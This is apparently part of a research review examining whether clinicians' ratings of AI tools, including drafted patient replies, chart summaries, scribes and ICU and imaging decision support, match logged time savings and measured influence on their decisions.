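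The software also drafted answers to the 80% of messages that never received a reply. Suppose staff answer 20 of every 100 messages and start from the draft for about four, saving 24 seconds each time, or 96 seconds in total. Glancing at the other 96 drafts for one second each would cancel that saving. The median time for drafted replies would still be 24 seconds lower, because it excludes time spent on unused drafts.

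A far larger study from Columbia University's medical centre, Yesil's *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (2026), covered 983,154 first responses by 1,542 clinicians between March 2023 and May 2025. The medical centre introduced Epic's drafting tool in December 2024. Adopting the tool was associated with an 8.6% longer turnaround, but replies that used a draft had a 29.5% shorter turnaround.

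The two findings are compatible if clinicians mostly use drafts for simple messages. For example, patients might wait two hours for an answer about a refill and ten hours for one about a new symptom. If clinicians used drafts only for refills, the drafted replies would take 80% less time than the others, even if the drafts had no effect on reply times. Turnaround also usually includes the hours a message waits in the inbox, so a shorter turnaround doesn't necessarily mean less work.

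After-hours work did not fall at Columbia. The share of replies sent after hours changed by 0.61 percentage points overall, which was not statistically significant. Using a draft lowered that share by 3.67 points for test result questions that arrived during the day and raised it by 4.52 points for messages that arrived outside working hours. Yesil suggests that a ready-made draft makes it easier to answer from home in the evening. The after-hours results changed with the definition of working hours, which also complicated the Hawaiian scribe study.

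*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025. In the pilots with real patients, measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

### How much of a draft a clinician would change

If checking and correcting cancel out the time AI drafts save, better drafts might solve the problem. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated editing effort by comparing AI drafts with replies clinicians had written. Software searched each draft for every sentence of the clinician's reply. It counted content missing from the draft as an addition the clinician would have to make, and content found only in the draft as a deletion.

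The best large commercial model that Seegmiller and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra instructions, produced drafts containing 43% of what the clinician had written, but only 20% of the drafts' content matched the clinician's reply. The combined score was 0.26, which they interpret as a 26% reduction in editing. When they used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was 0.24. Clinicians differ so much in what they would write that a colleague's reply would need about as much editing as the AI's. Newer models may write better drafts, but they will not match a clinician's own reply much more closely unless they learn that clinician's preferences.

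The 26% figure was calculated from text, without timing any editing. The calculation treats deleting a sentence as the same amount of work as writing one, though deleting is usually quicker. It also counts every difference as an edit, but a busy doctor may accept a draft they would have worded differently. Both assumptions probably make editing look like more work than it is. However, the calculation leaves out the time needed to read the draft and check its facts.

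The study also found that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions or training did so in 2% of drafts. Those models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The AI suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

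Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says colleagues estimate that drafts save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He also suggests that better drafts could save a busy clinician "an hour or two of work a day". That is more than the total time clinicians spend in the inbox, which is 50 minutes a day according to a figure cited by Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues. Dartmouth has left measuring editing time to future work.

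Clinicians' impressions of editing effort also need checking against logs. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians expected to do less editing on drafts from two models managed by their institution than on Epic's drafts. The comparison used 51 selected messages and did not establish whether the better drafts would reduce workload.

### Drafted explanations of test results

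Stanford built a similar tool to explain laboratory, imaging and pathology results to patients, and tried it in primary care from January to March 2025. In *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations* (Shah, Nair and colleagues, 2025), 71% of respondents agreed that the tool improved efficiency. Their median estimate was 1.1 minutes saved per result, with answers ranging from 5.0 minutes saved to 3.3 minutes lost.

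These estimates are the only time figures in the study. Several of its researchers also worked on the 2023 message pilot, in which clinicians still believed after five weeks that drafts saved time, although there was no measurable saving. Only 93 of the 244 clinicians who used the new tool (38%) answered the survey, and the rest may have found it less useful.

Even if the estimate of 1.1 minutes saved per explanation is right, clinicians may not spend less time on test results overall. About 42% of respondents felt motivated to send explanations more often, and one appreciated that the drafts covered results the clinician "often used to skip". Suppose a doctor used to write ten explanations a day at three minutes each. With the tool, each takes 1.9 minutes, but the doctor now sends 16, so the total is still about 30 minutes. Six more patients get an explanation, a benefit that an estimate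 of minutes saved doesn't include.

Explanations can also create work later. One clinician used the drafts less because patients who received them wrote back with more questions. Those extra messages would not be included in an estimate of the time saved per result or a log of the time spent writing each explanation. Shah and colleagues recommend that future evaluations measure both the time clinicians spend in the inbox and the number of messages they receive.

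## Prior experience with digital tools: chart summaries tested by chosen volunteers

Clinicians at Stanford had an opinion of AI-drafted replies before they had used one. Clinicians also bring skills and habits to a new tool, which can affect how they rate it and how much time it saves them. In a New York pilot of AI chart summaries, these influences are hard to separate from the effect of the tool because the hospital recruited people who had already taken part in digital projects.

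### The NYU Langone pilot

Clinicians usually read a patient's earlier notes before a visit. In November 2024, NYU Langone Health, a university health system, gave 22 clinicians from nine specialties a tool to shorten this reading. The tool is part of Epic and uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to condense earlier notes into a brief summary, which appears when the clinician opens the chart. Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* that NYU Langone chose clinicians with a record of joining digital health projects, that all of them volunteered, and that the group was likely to be more receptive to new technology than others.

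After a month, all 22 answered a survey. Twelve (55%) said the summaries saved them time, and 14 (64%) said they would prefer to work for a practice that offered them. Only seven (32%) reported better overall efficiency. These answers can all be true, since saving time on one task does not necessarily shorten the working day.

The researchers also took review time per visit from Epic's Signal dashboard for August to October 2024 and for December 2024 to February 2025. Seventeen clinicians had enough appointments for complete data. The researchers split them into two groups at 3.4 minutes a visit, the institution's average.

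| Group | Clinicians | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17 | 3:22 | 3:04 | −18 s |
| Slow reviewers (over 3.4 minutes) | 6 | 5:58 | 5:09 | −49 s |
| Fast reviewers | 11 | 1:57 | 1:56 | −1 s |

The overall fall could easily be due to chance (P = .22), and six of the 17 clinicians became slower. The difference between slow and fast reviewers was statistically significant (P = .03). Silberlust and colleagues conclude that the summaries seem to help slow reviewers most.

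These averages count every clinician equally, but the six slow reviewers handled only a quarter of the visits. Averaged over visits, the saving was about 13 seconds. The logs also left out the time clinicians spent waiting for summaries. Clinicians gave feedback on 444 summaries and marked 44 as too slow to generate.

Twelve of 22 clinicians reported saving time, and logged review time fell for 11 of 17, but the article doesn't show whether these were the same people. In San Francisco, the group results from the survey and the logs also agreed, but that agreement disappeared when researchers matched each physician's answer to a log.

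### Regression to the mean

A clinician's average review time over three months depends partly on habit and partly on luck, such as how many patients with long histories happened to book. Some clinicians who look slow in one period were unlucky, and their luck will probably be more ordinary in the next. Their average review time then falls even though their work has not changed, an effect called regression to the mean.

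Suppose that four clinicians all usually take four minutes, and that luck adds or subtracts a minute in each period.

| Clinician | Usual time | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| B | 4 min | 5 min | 3 min |
| C | 4 min | 3 min | 5 min |
| D | 4 min | 3 min | 3 min |

A researcher who splits the clinicians after the autumn will label A and B slow and C and D fast. In winter both pairs average four minutes, so the slow pair is a minute faster than before and the fast pair a minute slower, without any tool. If a tool also saves everyone 30 seconds in winter, the slow pair improves by 90 seconds and the fast pair gets 30 seconds worse. The researcher may wrongly conclude that the tool helps slow clinicians and hinders fast ones.

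Real clinicians differ in their usual speed, so they move less than in this example. If their averages in two periods have a correlation of *r* and are equally spread out, a group that starts *d* seconds above the average will on average fall by (1 − *r*) × *d*. In New York, each extra minute of review time at the start was associated with an additional fall of 0.143 minutes (P = .046). Regression to the mean alone would produce the same slope if the two periods had a correlation of 0.857, which is plausible for a working habit.

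The slow reviewers started 156 seconds above the average, so regression to the mean at that rate would account for 0.143 × 156, or about 22, seconds of their 49-second fall. The general fall of 18 seconds accounts for most of the rest. The remaining nine seconds or so are a sign that slow reviewers benefited more than others.

Regression to the mean is a weaker explanation for the general fall, because NYU Langone didn't choose people for being slow. The fall could be due to the summaries, the season or chance. Silberlust and colleagues acknowledge the risk of regression to the mean and the lack of a control group. Choosing their cut-off in advance stopped them from picking whichever split looked best, but it doesn't prevent regression to the mean.

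A control group would have helped to separate these explanations. Suppose NYU Langone had followed similar volunteers without the tool and split them into slow and fast groups at the same 3.4 minutes. If the slow controls had sped up by 40 seconds, only nine of the 49 seconds that slow reviewers saved could be credited to the summaries, but if the slow controls hadn't changed, all 49 could be. If the fast controls had slowed down by about 12 seconds, as regression to the mean predicts, the fast reviewers' one-second gain would amount to a saving of about 13 seconds.

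### Volunteers and practice

The controls would also have to resemble the volunteers. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (Pearlman, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared 125 University of Chicago clinicians who volunteered to try an AI scribe with 478 who did not use it. Before the pilot, the volunteers averaged 4.8 on Epic's proficiency score, which measures how much a clinician uses features such as search, and the others averaged 3.7. The volunteers also spent less time in notes, with a median of 7.5 minutes per appointment against 9.2.

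The San Francisco volunteers, by contrast, started out spending more time in notes than the national average. A hospital therefore has to check whether its volunteers are faster or slower than their colleagues.

The non-users in Chicago also got faster, by a median of 0.2 minutes per appointment. Pearlman and colleagues gave more weight to clinicians who resembled members of the other group, so that the two groups matched on proficiency, earlier note time and other characteristics. They then estimated that the scribe cut time in notes by 15.9%, or 1.8 minutes per appointment. Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured, such as enthusiasm.

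Practice can also make a tool seem to save time when it doesn't. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, asked eight physicians in Boston to answer 19 questions about the medical history of each of eight patients with heart failure. The physicians alternated between using the chart alone and using it with an AI summary. They averaged 9.45 minutes per patient with the summary and 10.30 without it, a difference that could easily be chance (P = .46). Their accuracy was also similar with and without the summary.

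During the same test, the average time fell from 12.50 minutes for the first patient to 8.57 for the last, as the physicians got used to the questions. That drop of almost four minutes is more than four times the difference between working with and without summaries. If all the physicians had reviewed the first four patients without summaries and the last four with them, much of the improvement from practice would have looked like time saved by AI.

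Seven of the eight physicians nevertheless said the summaries would save them time. They may be right about some cases, because physicians who relied on the summary for more questions finished faster. But the physicians chose when to rely on it, and may have done so mainly when a patient's history was simple or the summary was good.

### Warm comments and neutral scores in breast surgery

A breast surgery team in Boston was less enthusiastic. When patients have had their first tests elsewhere, a physician assistant reads their scanned reports and condenses them into a history for the surgeon. Park, Sather and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, tested a GPT-4o tool that drafts this history. The team used it for 62 patients in September 2025.

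Eight people answered the survey afterwards. On a five-point scale of whether the tool saved time, one chose 4, five chose the neutral 3 and two chose 2. Yet the comments included "super helpful" and "good tool". One person wrote that preparing a chart took "about the same amount of time, maybe slightly less". Ratings of mental demand and time pressure changed by two points or less on a 20-point scale from before the pilot to after it, a difference that could easily be chance.

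As with drafted replies to patients, the tool replaced some typing with checking, which could explain both the warm comments and the neutral scores. One respondent said "proofing" was a step they had not needed when they wrote their own histories. Another liked the content but spent a long time reformatting it to suit a particular surgeon.

These respondents could compare the tool with a task they knew well, which may be why their scores were neutral, but a sample of eight is too small to be sure. Fifteen people had answered the survey before the pilot, and staff changes explain part of the drop.

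Reported savings also varied widely between users of the same tool in *The Daily Dose* (2026), which evaluates AI summaries for a radiation oncology department. It estimates that respondents together saved about 560 minutes a day, using the midpoints of the ranges they selected, as in the estimate of reported hours in Hawaii. Respondents who reported saving more time were also more satisfied, though both answers came from the same survey.

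### Four kinds of experience

"Experienced user" can mean several things, and each kind of experience could push ratings up or down.

| Kind of experience | How it could raise ratings | How it could lower them |
|---|---|---|
| General comfort with technology | The tool is easier to learn | The user expects more of software |
| Use of similar tools | The user knows how to ask questions and check drafts, and often likes such tools | The user compares the tool with a good alternative |
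| Use of this tool | The user gets faster with practice | Novelty fades and the user meets more errors |
| Efficiency in the existing system | Skills carry over to the new tool | The user has less time to gain |

NYU Langone chose volunteers who had taken part in earlier digital projects. This probably selected people who were comfortable with technology and enthusiastic about it, and perhaps also efficient in Epic. Because one person can have all of these traits, the volunteers' ratings can't show which of them mattered.

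### Comfort with technology and range restriction in DR. INFO

In the Portuguese pilot of DR. INFO, volunteers rated time saving at 4.27 out of 5. Corga da Silva and colleagues also asked them how often they used clinical decision-support tools such as UpToDate. Of those who answered, 36% used them daily, 60% several times a week and 4% once a week. The volunteers also rated their comfort with technology on a scale of 1 to 5.

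Comfort had almost no correlation with perceived time saving among the 26 people (Spearman's rho, which compares rankings, was 0.060; p = .771). Corga da Silva and colleagues take this to suggest that people could use the interface whatever their earlier proficiency. But with so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.4, so a moderate correlation is still possible.

Range restriction is a further problem, because a correlation can only appear if people differ on the characteristic in question. Suppose that people who never use digital tools would rate DR. INFO at 3.0, monthly users at 3.8, and those who use such tools several times a week or daily at 4.3. A researcher who recruits only the last group will find a correlation of zero between experience and ratings, even though experience matters a great deal. In Portugal, 96% of respondents used such tools at least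 several times a week. The article's methods mention a correlation between frequency of use and ratings, but the results don't include one, and it could not have shown much in this group.

Corga da Silva and colleagues reasonably argue that frequent users were well placed to judge whether DR. INFO adds anything to an already digital workflow. But this pilot can't show how doctors who rarely look things up on a screen would rate the tool.

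A study with more varied participants did find a relationship between clinicians' attitudes to technology and their ratings. Nuutinen, Hiltunen and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Healthcare Professionals' Characteristics*, asked 139 clinicians in seven countries to plan treatment for older patients, first without and then with predictions from an AI tool called iCARE. Of these clinicians, 51% had used a decision-support system before. Clinicians who were one point more comfortable with technology on a five-point scale rated iCARE 0.38 points more useful on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.60). Those who were one point more open to new technology rated it 0.61 points more useful. Age and education made no clear difference.

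The two studies are compatible. Multiplying 0.38 by the spread of the comfort scores (1.14) and dividing by the spread of the usefulness scores (1.63) gives a correlation of roughly 0.27, which lies inside the interval for DR. INFO. The usual formula for range restriction shows what happens to a correlation *r* when a sample has only a fraction *u* of the full spread:

observed correlation = *r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

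If comfort varied half as much among the Portuguese volunteers as in the seven countries, a correlation of 0.27 would shrink to about 0.14. Reliably detecting a correlation that small would take about 400 volunteers. Corga da Silva and colleagues did not publish the spread of their comfort scores, so "half as much" is an assumption.

Using a tool may also shape clinicians' attitudes to AI. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* (Engan, Landstad and colleagues, 2026), 31 Norwegian physicians and psychologists used an AI scribe for four weeks. Those with a more favourable attitude to AI rated the scribe more useful (correlation 0.54, P = .002), while age was unrelated to the ratings. But the researchers measured attitudes after the four weeks, so a good experience with the scribe may have improved those attitudes.

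The Norwegian study excluded anyone who had used an AI scribe before, and 25 of the 31 participants (81%) still agreed to some degree that the scribe reduced documentation time. High ratings therefore don't require earlier experience with similar tools. Because the study included only beginners, it can't show how experienced users would have rated the scribe.

### Junior and senior clinicians

Junior users of DR. INFO tended to rate its help with decisions higher. Medical students gave it an average of 4.75, residents 4.43 and attending physicians 3.94. The correlation between years of practice and decision-support ratings was −0.381 (p = .055), just short of statistical significance. The correlation between years of practice and time-saving ratings was weaker (−0.182, p = .375).

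One explanation is that juniors know less and have more to gain. Nuutinen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which decision support improved performance more among less experienced clinicians. But the four students mainly used DR. INFO to study and prepare cases, so they may have rated it as a learning aid. At the senior end, a single head of service rated decision support 2.40. In a group of 26, these five people could account for much of the trend.

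Other surveys differ on how clinical experience relates to views of AI. In *Artificial intelligence and ChatGPT literacy among surgical healthcare professionals*, 46% of residents and 37% of medical students thought AI moderately or very useful for planning surgery, compared with 27% of consultants. In *Clinical experience and perception of risk affect the acceptance and trust*, less experienced gastroenterologists valued AI less than their more experienced colleagues did, at least among those who considered it low-risk. The researchers suggest that juniors may see learning to use AI as too much effort for the benefit.

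Years in practice reflect several kinds of experience. A senior doctor may know more medicine, be faster in the EHR and be less comfortable with new software than a resident. Logged time savings don't follow seniority in a simple way. In Chicago, scribe users with 11 to 20 years in practice spent 23.4% less time in notes than comparable non-users. The estimated reduction was 11.1% for newer clinicians and 9.1% for those with more than 20 years, though the 9.1% reduction could be due to chance. The confidence intervals overlap, so the groups may not differ.

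### A stricter comparison, or less to gain

Earlier tools can affect opinions of new ones. In *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) used interviews to study a scribe built into the EHR in a National Health Service pilot in England. Participants who already knew a stand-alone, phone-based scribe generally preferred it to the new one, while people who adopted the built-in scribe during the pilot tended to be more optimistic about its potential.

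A stricter comparison is one explanation, but the products also differed. Users could adjust the stand-alone scribe's templates themselves, whereas the supplier had to approve changes to the built-in scribe. The interviews can't separate the effect of habit from that of a real advantage.

Experience with a similar service doesn't always make people harder to please. In *AI-Powered Ambient Scribe Technology Experiences Among Emergency Physicians*, four of the eight respondents who had worked with human scribes preferred the AI, as did three of the six who had not. Groups this small can reveal only very large differences.

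Clinicians who already work efficiently in the existing system have less time to save with any tool. The English general practitioners typed short notes during consultations and had become quick at it, so they saw little reason to change. One said that reading the scribe's account of a previous consultation took five minutes, compared with 20 seconds for their own brief notes. Efficient documenters in San Francisco also saved less time, but ratings there were not associated with time savings, so an efficient clinician may still rate a scribe highly.

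### Users, non-users and expectations

People who use AI usually rate it more highly than people who don't. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,235 staff at two American health systems for *Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of AI in Clinical Practice*. Compared with occasional users, daily users had about twice the odds of expecting AI to raise their productivity over the next five years (odds ratio 1.95), while rare users had about a fifth of the odds (0.22). Staff aged 29 or under were the most sceptical age group and rarely used AI. In *Acceptance and Use of Generative AI in Clinical Rehabilitation*, 21% of 110 users doubted that AI improved clinical performance, compared with 48% of 154 non-users.

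Chen and colleagues conclude that greater exposure increases optimism, but they surveyed people only once. Optimists may use AI more, and people who tried it and were disappointed may now count as rare users. Chen and colleagues call for research into whether exposure or optimism comes first.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of AI help with diagnosis, gives somewhat better evidence because it surveyed participants before and after they used the tool. The share open to using AI for complex clinical reasoning rose from 91% to 99% (p = .011). This shows that a short trial can make clinicians slightly more willing to use AI, but almost all of them were willing to begin with, and willingness isn't evidence that the tool helped.

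Surveys about specific effects find the opposite pattern. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reports on a 2026 survey of 215 breast radiologists. The survey, led by Azadeh Elmi of the University of California, San Diego, compared what non-users expected from cancer-detection AI with what users reported.

| Effect of AI | Non-users who expected it | Users who reported it |
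|---|---|---|
| Fewer patients recalled for further tests | 59.3% | 34.7% |
| Fewer biopsies | 36.4% | 9.1% |
| Less burnout | 56.0% | 29.4% |

The users and non-users are different people, possibly at hospitals with different budgets and workloads. Experience may have lowered inflated hopes, but the gap between the two groups doesn't measure that effect. To measure it, researchers would need to ask the same radiologists before and after their hospital introduced AI. The users also gave only their impressions of recall and biopsy rates, which a hospital could count.

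The two patterns can coexist. A daily user may be optimistic about AI's effect on work over five years and still report that the tool they use has not reduced biopsies. A hospital shouldn't rely on a general question about attitudes to find out whether a tool reduces biopsies.

Evidence on how ratings change as clinicians get used to a particular tool is especially thin. NYU Langone surveyed its volunteers once, after a month, the Norwegian researchers surveyed theirs after four weeks, and the DR. INFO diaries covered five working days. None of these can show whether, over a year, ratings rise with practice or fall as the novelty fades. None of the three related an individual's experience to both their rating and their logged time. The iCARE study recorded clinicians' experience and ratings but not the time they saved in practice, and the Chicago study had their experience and logs but no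 ratings.

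## Rated usefulness and influence on decisions: ICU prescribing and image reading

Hospitals buy decision support to change what clinicians decide, whereas scribes, drafted replies and chart summaries are meant to save them time. Decision support should therefore be measured by whether doctors who see its advice act differently from those who don't. In an experiment with intensive care doctors, AI advice changed the doses they prescribed, but their ratings of the AI's explanations did not correlate with how closely they followed the advice.

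### The same patient with and without advice

Patients with sepsis often need intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. A badly wrong dose of either can kill, and decades of research have not settled the best dose for each patient. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 doctors to choose the next hour's doses of both for patients described on a computer screen. The AI recommendations came from the AI Clinician, a system trained on the records of 17,083 patients from intensive care units (ICUs) in Boston.

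Each doctor worked through 16 cases. The first four were for practice. The other 12 came from a pool of 24 patients, and the doctor saw each of them under one of four conditions:

- the patient's data alone
- the data and the range of doses that other doctors had given to similar patients
- the data and the AI's suggested doses
- the data, the AI's suggested doses and an explanation

The AI sorts patients into 750 groups, and the explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of their group. Every doctor worked under all four conditions, with different patients in each. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so Nagendran and colleagues could compare doses for the same patient across conditions. Suppose doctors who see only the data give a patient 100 ml of fluid an hour on average. Those who also see an AI suggestion of 250 ml give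 180, and those who see the suggestion with its explanation give 185. The suggestion shifts the dose by 80 ml an hour, and the explanation adds 5.

The next table shows the average shift from the dose that doctors chose with the data alone.

| Added information | Fluid, ml per hour | Vasopressor, micrograms per kg per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (P = .87) | 0.04 (P = .20) |
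| AI suggestion | 90 (P = .002) | 0.05 (P = .01) |
| AI suggestion and explanation | 85 (P = .007) | 0.05 (P = .002) |

The AI suggestion shifted both doses, but the explanation made no measurable difference. The averages probably overstate the influence, because they count 50 ml more and 50 ml less as the same shift. Two groups of doctors with identical information would also differ somewhat by chance, which may be why a 70 ml shift was not statistically significant. Doctors took about 80 seconds per case under every condition, so the advice didn't save time.

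### Low ratings from doctors who changed their doses

After the experiment, the doctors rated how likely they would be to use an AI system for sepsis prescriptions, from 1 to 5. Doctors in training averaged 2.55 and consultants 2.16. They rated the usefulness of the explanations even lower, at 2.22 and 1.97. Yet the same doctors had just changed their prescriptions after seeing the system's advice, so a hospital that had only these ratings might wrongly expect its doctors to ignore the system. In most of the scribe studies, by contrast, users reported more benefit than the logs showed.

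Nagendran and colleagues also found no correlation between each doctor's rating of the explanations and the gap between the dose the doctor prescribed and the dose the AI suggested. Doctors' general attitude to AI, measured before the experiment, hardly predicted the gap either (correlations of about −0.08 for fluid and −0.07 for the vasopressor, neither statistically significant). Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations.

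This conclusion is reasonable, but the missing correlation doesn't prove that the ratings were wrong. The gap measures agreement with the AI, so a doctor who would have chosen the AI's dose anyway has a gap of zero without having been influenced. A doctor may also find the list very useful because it shows that the AI relied on an irrelevant measurement, and therefore prescribe something else. Several doctors commented that the listed measurements made little physiological sense.

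### Safe and unsafe advice in a simulated ICU

The same group then built a more realistic test in a simulation suite, with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Thirty-eight doctors each assessed six patients with sepsis and chose the two doses. They then saw an AI recommendation, with four kinds of explanation, on a large screen and could revise their doses. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves. Four were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

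Because each doctor prescribed before and after seeing the advice, the researchers could calculate its influence on a single decision:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (advised dose − initial dose)

A doctor who starts at 100 ml an hour, sees advice of 300 and settles on 150 has moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, so the influence is 0.25. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1.

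The formula doesn't measure how much the patient's treatment changed. A doctor who raises a vasopressor from 0.10 to 0.12 because the AI advised 0.12 scores 1. A doctor who raises it from 0.10 to 0.18 because the AI advised a dangerous 0.50 scores only 0.2, though the dose rises four times as much. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in influence between safe and unsafe advice. Yet the average vasopressor dose shifted by 0.01 after safe advice and by 0.08 after unsafe advice. Fluid doses, however, shifted more after safe advice (80 ml an hour, against 40 after unsafe advice).

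Festor and colleagues also asked whether the doctors would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. About 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead, although in some cases the doctor had asked for a second opinion. When the nurse argued for the AI's recommendation, two junior doctors withdrew their objections to an unsafe dose. Doctors would probably miss more errors in real use, because the experiment's unsafe doses were deliberately extreme.

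The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the 38. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* that doctors looked at the AI screen more often when its advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation, not the explanations. The explanations therefore don't seem to have helped doctors catch bad advice, but the sample was too small to rule out that they did.

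Doctors gave the explanations an average rating of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and their ratings of each type did not correlate with how often they had looked at it. The explanation they rated lowest, at 1.4, described the past patients who had most influenced the AI. It drew about six times as much gaze as its size on the screen would predict, more than any other explanation. It also contained a lot of text, so doctors may have needed longer to read it. Eye tracking measures attention, which can reflect confusion as well as interest.

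### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

AI advice can influence a doctor without helping, because the advice may be wrong. The sepsis experiments can't measure benefit, since nobody knows the best dose. Images of skin lesions are better suited to this because their diagnoses are known. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether 24 lesions were benign or malignant, first alone and then with an AI's answer. They told the dermatologists that the AI was 80% accurate, and made it wrong on five lesions.

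| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Cases | What the advice did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 | Corrected an error |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 | Nothing, though it could have helped |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | Caused an error |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 | Nothing |
| Right | Right | Nearly always right | 2,853 | Confirmed a right answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Nearly always wrong | 546 | Confirmed a wrong answer |

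In 221 cases, a dermatologist switched to the AI's opposite answer. A study of influence would count all 221 switches, but 82 of them replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, so the net gain was 57 correct answers out of 5,352. Accuracy rose from 64% to 65%. The AI was right 79% of the time, so the dermatologists would have scored much higher by always following it. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which counted dermatologists as wrong when they left the slider near the middle.

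A usefulness rating leaves out most of what the table shows. A dermatologist who switches to the AI's answer finds the advice convincing whether the switch corrects an error or causes one, and would probably give both the same rating unless somebody later told them the diagnosis. When the AI confirms a wrong answer, it may even be reassuring. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians became significantly more confident in their decisions with an AI tool and rated their trust in it 5.18 out of 7, but their diagnostic accuracy did not improve significantly. Only 16 clinicians took part, so the study could have missed a real improvement.

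Asking clinicians how much they trust a tool is not a much better guide to its influence on their decisions. Among the dermatologists, stated trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how far they moved towards the AI's answer (a correlation of about 0.24). Those who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept right advice when they were wrong, but also more likely to give up a right answer when the AI was wrong. High trust is therefore a good sign only if the tool is usually right where the doctor is wrong.

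Clinicians may also accept advice that they trust less. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 invented cases each, with AI advice that was wrong in 11 of them. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their trust in wrong advice about 0.8 points lower than their trust in correct advice, but they still accepted the wrong advice half the time (374 of 748 cases). They rejected 16% of the correct advice, and 40% of the recommendations they accepted were wrong.

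These figures probably don't apply to hospitals. The participants came from a paid online panel that did not check their professional licences, and the AI was wrong more often than right, so no hospital would buy it. But the ICU doctors' stated opinions were also a poor guide to their behaviour.

### Radiologists' opinions of a brain haemorrhage detector

Radiologists have used AI in routine work for longer than most other doctors, and surveys of them are often less favorable to AI than surveys about AI scribes. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely for a national American service. Software marked suspected bleeding on head scans, and the radiologists made the final decision.

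| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| I trust the AI when it agrees with my own interpretation | 50.8% |
| The AI correctly identifies most haemorrhages | 32.3% |
| I would recommend continued use | 29.2% |
| False alarms are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| The AI has reduced my interpretation time | 10.8% |
| I look less thoroughly when the AI finds nothing | 6.2% |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% |

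False alarms were the most common complaint, and they are hard to avoid when the condition is rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 scans show bleeding, and the software finds 18 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the scans without bleeding. It will produce 49 false alarms and 18 correct ones. A radiologist who sees that nearly three in four alarms are false may reasonably conclude that the software is poor, and may also assume that it often misses bleeding, although in this example it finds 90% of cases.

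Radiologists' own accounts may understate how much AI affects their diagnoses. Only 3% said they trust the AI when it disagrees with them, but someone who looks less carefully after a negative AI result may not notice doing so, or may not want to admit it. Del Gaizo and colleagues acknowledge that survey data alone cannot establish whether AI changes diagnostic behaviour.

In principle, the radiologists' answers could have been checked against their reading times. An earlier evaluation in the same service, *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024), covered 61,704 head scans and used reading times from before and after the software arrived. But the survey was anonymous, so nobody can match each radiologist's answers to their times, the way Adler-Milstein and colleagues did with scribes in San Francisco.

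### Timed readings

One hospital department collected both measurements and ratings. In *Prospective effects of an artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection system for prostate imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2023), observers timed radiologists reading 50 prostate MRI scans before the department introduced a detection tool and 41 afterwards. The average case took 17.0 minutes before and 18.8 after, a difference that could easily be chance (P = .51). For highly suspicious cases, diagnostic reading time rose from 15.7 minutes to 23.1 (P = .02). The radiologists' ratings of their own workload and stress did not change.

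Here the ratings and the measured times roughly agreed, since neither showed that the AI lightened the work. The extra seven minutes on suspicious cases may have been worthwhile if the radiologists were examining the AI's findings carefully, but the study did not test whether their diagnoses improved. It was also small and had no comparison group.

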